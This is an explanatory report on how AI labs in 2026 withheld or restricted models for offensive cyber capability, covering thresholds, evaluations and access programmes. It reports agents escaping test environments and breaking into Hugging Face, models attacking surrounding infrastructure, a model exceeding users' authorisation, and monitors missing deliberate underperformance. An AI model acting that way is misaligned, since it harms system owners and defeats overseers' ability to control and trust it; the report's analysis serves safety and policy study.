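# Withholding an AI model because of its offensive capability: release decisions, usage policies and outside scrutiny

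## What it means to withhold a model for its offensive capability

An AI company withholds a model when it keeps a finished model from general release while its own staff, and perhaps some chosen partners, still use it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three leading American developers, each withheld at least one model, wholly or in part. Each said that attackers might use the model's offensive capability, which is its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems or to carry out an intrusion.

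### Flaws in software and the people who look for them

Nearly all software contains bugs, and most of them are no worse than annoying. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone make a system do something its owner never meant to allow, such as exposing a private file or running a stranger's commands. An exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that takes advantage of a vulnerability. The distinction matters because it can take a lot of skilled work to develop a working exploit after finding a vulnerability.

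*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the best-known withheld model, gives two examples of such capability. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusually good security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. An attacker often has to link several flaws, and the model did this in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

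These flaws were zero-days, which Anthropic defines as flaws previously unknown to the software's developers. The name refers to the number of days the developers have had to prepare a fix. No patch exists for a zero-day, so even installing every update promptly does not protect against it. Once the developers publish a patch, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it remains on every machine that has not been updated.

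Defenders and attackers both look for software vulnerabilities by reading the code, forming a suspicion and trying to trigger the fault. They differ only in what they do afterwards, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker breaks in. Even writing an exploit is poor evidence of ill will. A maintainer with a hundred bug reports will want proof of which ones matter, and companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and explain how they did it. Whether the work is honest or criminal depends on who owns the system and whether the owner agreed, and neither fact appears in the code that a model reads.

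The same ability serves attack and defence, which people in the field call dual use. The labs do not dispute this. Google DeepMind gives selected defenders early access to Google's models through its *Fairwind Program*, and on the program's page it describes the same capabilities in the wrong hands as "an equally powerful threat". Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, made much the same point to reporters about his company's model. A lab therefore cannot simply train out the dangerous part and keep the useful part, so it has to decide who may use the ability, or for what.

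### Who gets the model, and what they may do with it

Releasing a model and setting rules for its use are separate decisions, and labs write a separate policy for each. A release policy covers whether, when, to whom and in what form a lab makes a model available. A usage policy covers what people with access may do with it.

Suppose a lab has a model that can write good essays and working exploits. Three people want it: a student with an essay due, a tester hired by a hospital to probe its network, and an extortionist who wants to shut that network down. The lab can keep exploits from the extortionist through either its release policy or its usage policy. It could release the model only to the tester and let her ask for anything, or it could release the model to everyone but forbid exploits and install a filter that blocks requests for them.

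The two rules burden different people and fail in different ways. Under the release rule, the student can't use the model at all, for reasons unrelated to essays. Under the usage rule, the student can use it, but the tester loses the tool she needed unless the lab makes an exception for her, in which case its usage policy also depends on who the user is. Restricted release fails when the lab approves the wrong person or a thief takes over the tester's account. A filter fails when the extortionist finds a bypass, a way to get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

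Some labs release a model widely but restrict what it can do. In June 2026 Anthropic widely released a version of its withheld model that blocks cybersecurity tasks (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI restricted both abilities and access with its model Astra. Fried reported that the public would get the model while a small group of testers got its most advanced security features. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work. Whether Astra was "released" or "withheld" in September 2026 therefore depends on whether one counts models or abilities, and news reports that use different words can describe the same arrangement.

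### The precedent of GPT-2

An earlier case of a lab holding back a model was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model with suitable code and hardware. OpenAI declined to publish the full model's weights, training data or training code, and released a much smaller version instead (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It feared misleading news articles, impersonation, and the mass production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages, and was hardly concerned with the model being used to break into computers.

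OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It hoped that withholding the model would reduce the number of organisations able to do so at first, and give the field time to discuss how to publish such systems. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, was one of the seven people who signed the post.

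Six months later, MIT Technology Review recalled that some AI researchers had seen the decision to withhold the model as a smart precaution, while others had dismissed it as a publicity stunt. That accusation was hard to answer at the time because hardly anyone outside the lab could run the full model and check whether the alarm was justified.

In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal with what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions over time. The public got a model of 345 million parameters, and selected partners in AI and security research got the two largest. Each stage was meant to inform the next. When OpenAI published a 774-million-parameter version in August, it planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the version just published could change the plan. Neither changed it, and the largest weights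 came out 264 days after OpenAI announced the model, on 5 November 2019, the date of Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

By then some of the reasons for waiting no longer applied. Others had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. The small difference made release easier to justify. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is limited evidence, because one would expect little misuse whether the delay had worked or the model had never been dangerous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

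Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 models on extremist material and used them to generate synthetic propaganda for four ideologies. Anyone with the weights could do the same, and OpenAI had no means of stopping them. A staged release only delays this problem, because the developer cannot enforce a usage policy once the final stage has made the weights public.

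### Structured access

The alternative is never to release the weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named this approach and described it as controlled, arm's-length interaction between users and an AI system. The user sends a request to the developer's computers and gets an answer back. Shevlane says the developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. The second requirement is why he prefers cloud services to software that runs on the user's own machine. The Middlebury researchers could retrain GPT-2 because they had a copy of it.

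In 2019, OpenAI treated GPT-2 mainly as something to publish or not to publish, and it could not recall the model once it was published. To Shevlane, an AI system is also a tool that people can use without possessing it. A developer that keeps the tool can admit one customer and turn away another, allow a request today and block it tomorrow, or close an account. Only this kind of arrangement lets a lab handle the tester, the student and the extortionist separately. Users, however, have to accept the developer's judgement, because it keeps all the control it does not hand over. Shevlane saw much room for development in both the technology and the wider institutions around structured access.

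### The announcement of 7 April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The company claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. It offered the model to selected organisations so that they could repair important software before others had comparable tools. The launch partners in this programme, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google and Microsoft. Partners would use the model through Anthropic's own service or the big cloud platforms, which is structured access in Shevlane's sense.

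Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned and what had been fixed. For unpatched flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which lets the company prove later what it knew in April without revealing the flaws in the meantime.

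Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its skill at hacking to its skill at programming and reasoning. Withholding the model therefore also kept its programming and reasoning skills from the public. Anthropic intended the release rule to be temporary, with a usage rule eventually replacing it. Its stated goal was to let users deploy models of this class at scale once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky model.

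Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely, just as OpenAI had expected in 2019 that others would reproduce GPT-2. Both labs wanted time, OpenAI for a discussion and Anthropic for repairs, which one can at least try to count. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, wrote the same day that the restriction sounded necessary to him, but he was judging Anthropic's account of a model that the public could not use.

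### From June to December 2026

Further decisions followed quickly, and governments and rival labs were soon involved.

- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the withheld model with guardrails against hacking, as described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026).
- 27 June: Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported that Anthropic was restoring some organisations' access to Mythos after a suspension.
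- 21 July: Google DeepMind (2026) announced that only governments and trusted partners would get 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding and patching flaws.
- 7 August: In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the company disclosed that its coming model Astra might have reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability that no earlier OpenAI model had reached, and paused some internal work on it.
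- 18 August: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) tied the need for stronger containment to Astra and to an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that arose from OpenAI's own testing.
- 1 September: OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and limited the model's strongest security features to a small group.
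- 3 September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public with added protections, which it listed in *Safety overview* (2026).
- 3 September: Google opened the Fairwind Program with a smaller security model, by the date given in Riley (2026), in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*.
- 9 September: Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relayed reports that Anthropic had for the first time left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests.
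- 28 September: OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.
- 30 September: Google began rolling out its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon, and outside the company only Fairwind members could use it, Riley reported.
- 6 October: Anthropic expanded its programme for verified security professionals to three tiers of access and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.
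- 5 November: OpenAI launched a version of Astra for vulnerability research, the subject of Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.
- 30 November: Anthropic put off the release of its newest model by six weeks, and possibly longer, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), so that in early December the model was still unreleased.

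Some entries concern the model's own conduct rather than what users might do with its offensive capability. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent and might exceed what its users had authorised. Anthropic gave both reasons in November. CyberScoop reported that the company thought its new model was more likely to help malicious users and also more likely to hack without anyone's permission. The distinction matters for policy because vetting customers does nothing about a model that misbehaves for a trustworthy customer.

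These decisions raise three questions. How does withholding a model interact with the rules on what its permitted users may do, given that either can partly replace the other? Can a lab, or a whole industry, consistently apply a rule for withholding models based on capability when rivals release models of similar strength and each model's abilities depend on the tools it is used with? Who outside the lab can check or overrule such a decision?

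## How a lab decides that a model is too capable to release

The decision has four main steps. A lab tests what a new model can do, compares the results with a threshold it wrote down beforehand, judges whether its safeguards are strong enough for that level of ability, and decides who gets the model and in what form. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published enough for outsiders to follow both companies through these steps, and both outcomes are surprising given the companies' rules. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to. OpenAI said that Astra had reached the highest level of offensive capability in its own framework, and released it two days later.

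### The written thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in a lab's safety framework, that triggers stronger safeguards or limits on release. The lab itself writes the framework, can amend it, and decides when a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, has two relevant levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in a real operation. (A hardened target is a system whose owner has closed off ways in, for instance by isolating programs from one another.) OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

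Critical is a much higher threshold. When OpenAI rated Astra, it said a model could meet this threshold in either of two ways. The first is to find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems in real use and turn them into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", all without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a broad goal.

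OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them during development too, because such a model could do damage from inside the lab before release. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls to match. OpenAI may release a model with either rating once it is satisfied that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

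Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the term "critical capability level", which is easily confused with OpenAI's "Critical" level. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the level for cybersecurity when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because this definition depends on harm, rather than on what the model can do to a certain class of system as OpenAI's does, a test score is not enough without an estimate of who would use the model and against whom. Before general release, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and its own governance body must accept the argument.

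Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no comparable threshold for hacking when the company decided whether to release Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, assesses the model against the threats that the policy does cover: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with making new ones, sabotage by a misaligned model, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. A separate chapter covers offensive capability.

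Anthropic had also just changed its policy. Earlier versions required it to determine, threat by threat, whether a model needed the protections of a given "AI Safety Level". Version 3.0, which Anthropic lists as taking effect on 24 February 2026, ended that requirement. The company must still address whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it now puts more weight on regular reports about the overall risk from all its models. Much of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers those reports and outside review of them.

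### What Anthropic measured

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. It was worried enough to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff across the company use an early version, a precaution it had never taken before. Staff got the model on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect, and Anthropic announced it publicly 42 days later. During those 42 days, Anthropic ran three tests of hacking skill whose results it published.

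Cybench is a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a small purpose-built system and retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on 35 of them ten times each, and it succeeded every time. A perfect score shows that the test is too easy for the model, but gives little indication of how much harder a challenge it could solve. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative for its strongest models.

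CyberGym is closer to real work because the model gets a rough description of a known flaw in a real open-source project and has to trigger it. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 with one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous leading model.

Triggering a flaw is not the same as exploiting it, so Anthropic tested exploitation separately, using the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had earlier found flaws in version 147, which Mozilla fixed in version 148, but it had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned this task into a test. It gave each model a collection of crashes in 50 categories and asked it to identify which ones an attacker could exploit, then use one to read a secret and copy it elsewhere, which the browser's JavaScript should never be able to do. Each model had five tries per category, 250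 in all, and received half marks for partial control.

Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, but nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws. Anthropic therefore took those two out and ran the test again. The model still did better than its predecessors, and altogether it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and that one unreliably. (Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better without the two best flaws. Anthropic's guess is that it had recognised them as promising, failed to exploit them, and so spent less effort on the others.)

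The Firefox result is the most informative of the three because it isolates the step at which earlier models had failed. But it doesn't demonstrate an attack on a browser as people run it, because Anthropic gave the models the crashes to start from and left out the sandbox, which keeps a compromised program away from the rest of the machine. When outside testers had an early version of Mythos Preview try to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, it found no new way to do so.

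Anthropic gave more weight to what the model had done with real software. With little human steering, Mythos Preview had found zero-days in both open-source and proprietary programs, and in many cases had written working exploits for them. This is strong evidence because the vulnerabilities were previously unknown, so the answers could not have leaked to the model. But a list of discoveries is hard to compare with a threshold, and nearly all the test scores that would be easier to compare had reached their maximum. Anthropic acknowledges that, with so many tests saturated, its risk assessment in general now relies on trends and on reports from its own staff, which it calls "inherently subjective".

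### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to measure how well a model can carry out a whole intrusion. The network has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The model starts without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

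Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did almost as well, completing the network in 2 of 10 attempts. On the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, it scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, at 71.4% against 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Neither difference means much. The gap on the expert tasks is within the margin of error, and the institute had earlier put Mythos Preview's score at 73%, a change larger than the gap between the two models. Ten attempts at the network are also very few. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for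 the true success rate.

Because GPT-5.5 was already on general sale, The Decoder concluded that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. It also mentioned critics' alternative explanation, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model widely.

Unlike separate puzzles, such a simulation can show that a model is able to plan a long attack and complete it without help, since an error early in an intrusion may spoil everything that depends on it. From the completed runs, the AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could by itself attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. The model began inside the network, so the test did not cover getting in. No security staff were watching, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. In a company with a competent security team, a single step that set off an alarm might lead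 somebody to cut off the compromised machine, so a model that can finish all 32 steps in the simulation might get no further than the fifth. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

Failure in a simulation is also hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete the institute's other network, "Cooling Tower", which ends in an attack on industrial controls. But it got stuck among the ordinary computers before reaching those controls, so the result isn't evidence that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. The institute had also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at the cap. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens would presumably succeed more often.

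### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The comparison with GPT-5.5 turned out to have used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a snapshot saved during training. Later checkpoints can be considerably stronger. In May the institute reported on a newer one in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5's result on "The Last Ones" was now 3 of 10.

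Even six successes against three could be luck. If two models were equally good and each succeeded about half the time, a gap at least that wide would appear in about a quarter of comparisons of this size. The result of three successes against none on "Cooling Tower" is also inconclusive.

The AI Security Institute also measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November estimate of every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the trend, but it is uncertain by how much because the institute had too few long tasks. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though the institute had deliberately limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task.

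Pooling many tests is the best way around these difficulties. In June, the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them on writing exploits, into a single index for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given its partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview much better at writing exploits. It attributed the earlier impression of a tie to the early checkpoint and to benchmarks on which both models scored too close to the maximum to show the difference that newer, harder benchmarks revealed.

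Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic's usage credits were paying for people to look for such flaws, and people who search harder find more. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

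Results from curl, a data-transfer program whose code is among the most heavily audited in the world, give some support to that suspicion. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview then found one more minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl's code is exceptionally clean, which makes it a poor guide to software in general, and other users were more impressed. Mozilla compared the model to elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

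Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in this part of the work was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That still saves defenders a good deal of labour, but it is a smaller advance than a large improvement in finding flaws would be.

The public evidence supports the part of Anthropic's case about exploiting flaws better than it supports the other part. The part about exploiting flaws also gives the stronger reason for withholding the model, because an attacker needs an exploit, while a defender can often repair a flaw without one.

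### Anthropic's decision

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The rest of the document supports this. Anthropic found the risk of catastrophe to be low or very low for the threats that the policy covers. For new chemical and biological weapons, it thought the risk would stay low even if everybody had access to the model, though with substantial uncertainty.

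The lab said it withheld the model because the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers by itself, which could speed up attacks if everyone had access.

The decision also involved a judgement about safeguards. Anthropic monitored its partners' use of the model with classifiers, separate systems that look for signs of misuse, but did not let them block anything because it wanted defenders to work freely. For a model on general release, it planned to block requests that hardly ever have an innocent purpose, and many or most of the riskier requests that sometimes do. In April it was relying mainly on its choice of partners, a safeguard that would no longer apply if the model were released to everyone.

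Readers disagreed about what the footnote implied. Some took it as an admission that the scaling policy had failed to control releases. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* thought this too pessimistic and suggested that Anthropic had limited the release because it had seen a specific threat, without believing that it had built a dangerously powerful general intelligence. The two readings are compatible, and perhaps the policy was never the right place for decisions about hacking. Still, anyone using the policy in March to predict which models Anthropic would withhold would have been wrong about this one.

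The decision was discretionary. Anthropic named no level of ability above which it would withhold a model, so outsiders have no rule to check the decision against. The company can lift the restriction, or decline to impose it on a stronger model, without breaking or amending its policy. Two months later it treated the successor differently, releasing it in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners, according to that model's system card.

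Anthropic's discretion over the decision also makes it hard to rule out other motives. If a written threshold had required the company to withhold the model, a shortage of computing power would have been a much less plausible explanation. Epoch AI's index shows that the company had a real capability to worry about, but not that this worry was its only reason.

A written policy covers only the dangers that the company foresaw and could define, and in April Anthropic had no threshold for hacking. If it had done only what its policy required, it would have put Mythos Preview on sale. It would be odd to fault Anthropic for being more careful than it had promised, though the public can't rely on a company's discretion the way it can rely on a promise.

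Anthropic went further than its policy required when it restricted access to Mythos, but it may not have met the policy's requirement to explain the risk. When the company releases a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of failing to do this on time.

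### OpenAI's decision

OpenAI's decision about Astra began with a capability threshold. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. It had not yet established that Astra was Critical. But the framework applies to development as well as release, so there was a good argument for acting on the possibility, because a lab that waits for proof is meanwhile running a possibly dangerous model under controls meant for a weaker one.

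OpenAI moved tests into isolated environments, reduced the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. When the system flags a probable breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

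Testing for offensive capability had by then proved dangerous itself. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments within three weeks, all with safeguards deliberately lowered. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI would be testing it next.

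The Critical threshold may not explain the whole slowdown. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks, and later said it did so in response to the Hugging Face incident. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The prospect of a Critical rating led OpenAI to add monitoring and apply the strictest security rules, and many Astra workloads stood idle until OpenAI had moved them to environments that met those rules. The incident and the possible rating required much the same fixes, and no one can now say how long either alone would have delayed the model.

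On 1 September OpenAI made the rating formal. It reported that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Answers to a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, so OpenAI also built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that were not part of the test.

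Experts led the next assessments. Astra built a complete exploit chain against a hardened browser, escaping the sandbox, a barrier Anthropic had left out of its Firefox test, and running commands on the underlying machine. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary account to full control. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, found similar results in its own challenges on real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while Sol had solved 34.

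The definition of Critical requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems but doesn't say how many. The examples that OpenAI described in detail concern one browser and one operating system, though both are among the hardest targets. Concluding that Astra meets the definition therefore takes some extrapolation, and a company more anxious to avoid the label could have argued that the model was still High. OpenAI chose the more cautious label, which was perhaps easier because it did not prevent a release.

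The release depended on OpenAI's judgement about safeguards. In a single post, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its protections were sufficient. On a set of attempted bypasses, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In another test, which OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the models were given very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Classifiers and monitoring provide protection in addition to the model's own behaviour.

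These figures are a large improvement on Sol's, but OpenAI had not said what figure would be enough, so it is hard to see how they could show that the improvement is sufficient. Whether 91.5% is reassuring depends on how much of the remaining 8.5% the other layers catch, and on how many tries an attacker gets before OpenAI closes the account. The standard for safeguards is little more than the word "sufficiently", which gives people less to debate than the capability threshold, which is at least defined.

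OpenAI disclosed at Astra's launch that its monitors failed to notice when it instructed the model to underperform on purpose. This failure could matter a great deal for a later model that scores just below a threshold, because the lab's case for lighter safeguards would assume that the model had performed as well as it could. It hardly matters for Astra's own rating, since a model that reaches the top level has evidently not underperformed by much.

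OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. A programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was later to extend access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions beyond the first small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that, for everybody else, the extra checks might slow down or stop even tasks unrelated to security. The top rating changed how OpenAI developed the model and who could use its full abilities, and it contributed to a delay of some weeks, but it did not prevent the model's public release.

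The rule that produced this outcome is also subject to change. On 18 August, between the warning and the rating, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to incorporate its new safeguards and reflect what future models can do. That seems sensible after the summer's events, but the next model may be judged under different rules.

### Later results on a hardened network

In December the AI Security Institute published a result that supports the Critical rating. Its new simulated network, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not build in a route for an attacker to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’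 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The calculation that gave a range of 7% to 65% for Mythos Preview's success rate puts GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate at about 74% or more. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, a figure from *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026).

The earlier simulations had a built-in solution, which may have made them easier than a network whose owner has tried to leave no way in. This network had no planted route, so that doubt doesn't apply here. The doubt about defenders remains, because no security team was watching this network either. Thesis9 adds that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so its result shows what the model can do for someone whom OpenAI has exempted from those safeguards or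 who has found a way past them.

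## Who is given access to a withheld model

In April 2026 Anthropic chose which organisations to invite to Project Glasswing, where they could use its strongest hacking tools. OpenAI instead let individuals and teams apply for access to its own through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. By December the two arrangements had become much more alike. Anthropic now takes applications, even from individuals, and OpenAI lifts some of Astra's safeguards only for organisations that pass a separate, stricter review.

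### Project Glasswing's invited members

Anthropic's eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but its announcement did not name them. The company expected its $100 million in usage credits to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, a run of 100 million tokens, the cap that the AI Security Institute set for its simulated networks, would cost between $2,500 and $12,500.

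Anthropic described the kind of organisation it had given access to Mythos Preview but gave no criteria for others to check whether they qualified. Only open-source maintainers could apply for access, through a separate programme called Claude for Open Source.

Later in April Anthropic planned to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House objected. An unnamed official told Bloomberg about the objection, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials including David Sacks, an AI adviser to the administration, believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. The government also had its own interest, because the National Security Agency was among the roughly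 50 existing users, and new members might have slowed service for them if computing power was short. But Anthropic said in a statement that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing further members with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

A month later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 new members, twice as many as in the plan the White House had opposed. It said it had worked closely with the US government and others for several weeks beforehand. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also gave a clearer criterion than before, which was that a successful attack on each member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare.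 Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), more than 200 companies and governments had access by the following week, and organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. Lobbying is to be expected when a company hands out something valuable and most of those who want it have no application form to fill in. Lobbying favours organisations that already know somebody at the lab.

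Anthropic also temporarily lost control over who could use its model. A US export-control order of 12 June led it to shut off Mythos 5, which it had just offered to Glasswing members as an upgrade. Two weeks later the government partly reversed the order and approved access for more than 100 American organisations, according to *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (The News International, 2026).

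### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions had hindered honest work, because the company can rarely tell from a request alone what the user intends. Checking identities gives it some evidence about the user. Individuals could go through an automated identity check, and teams that wanted more permissive models could ask for an invitation.

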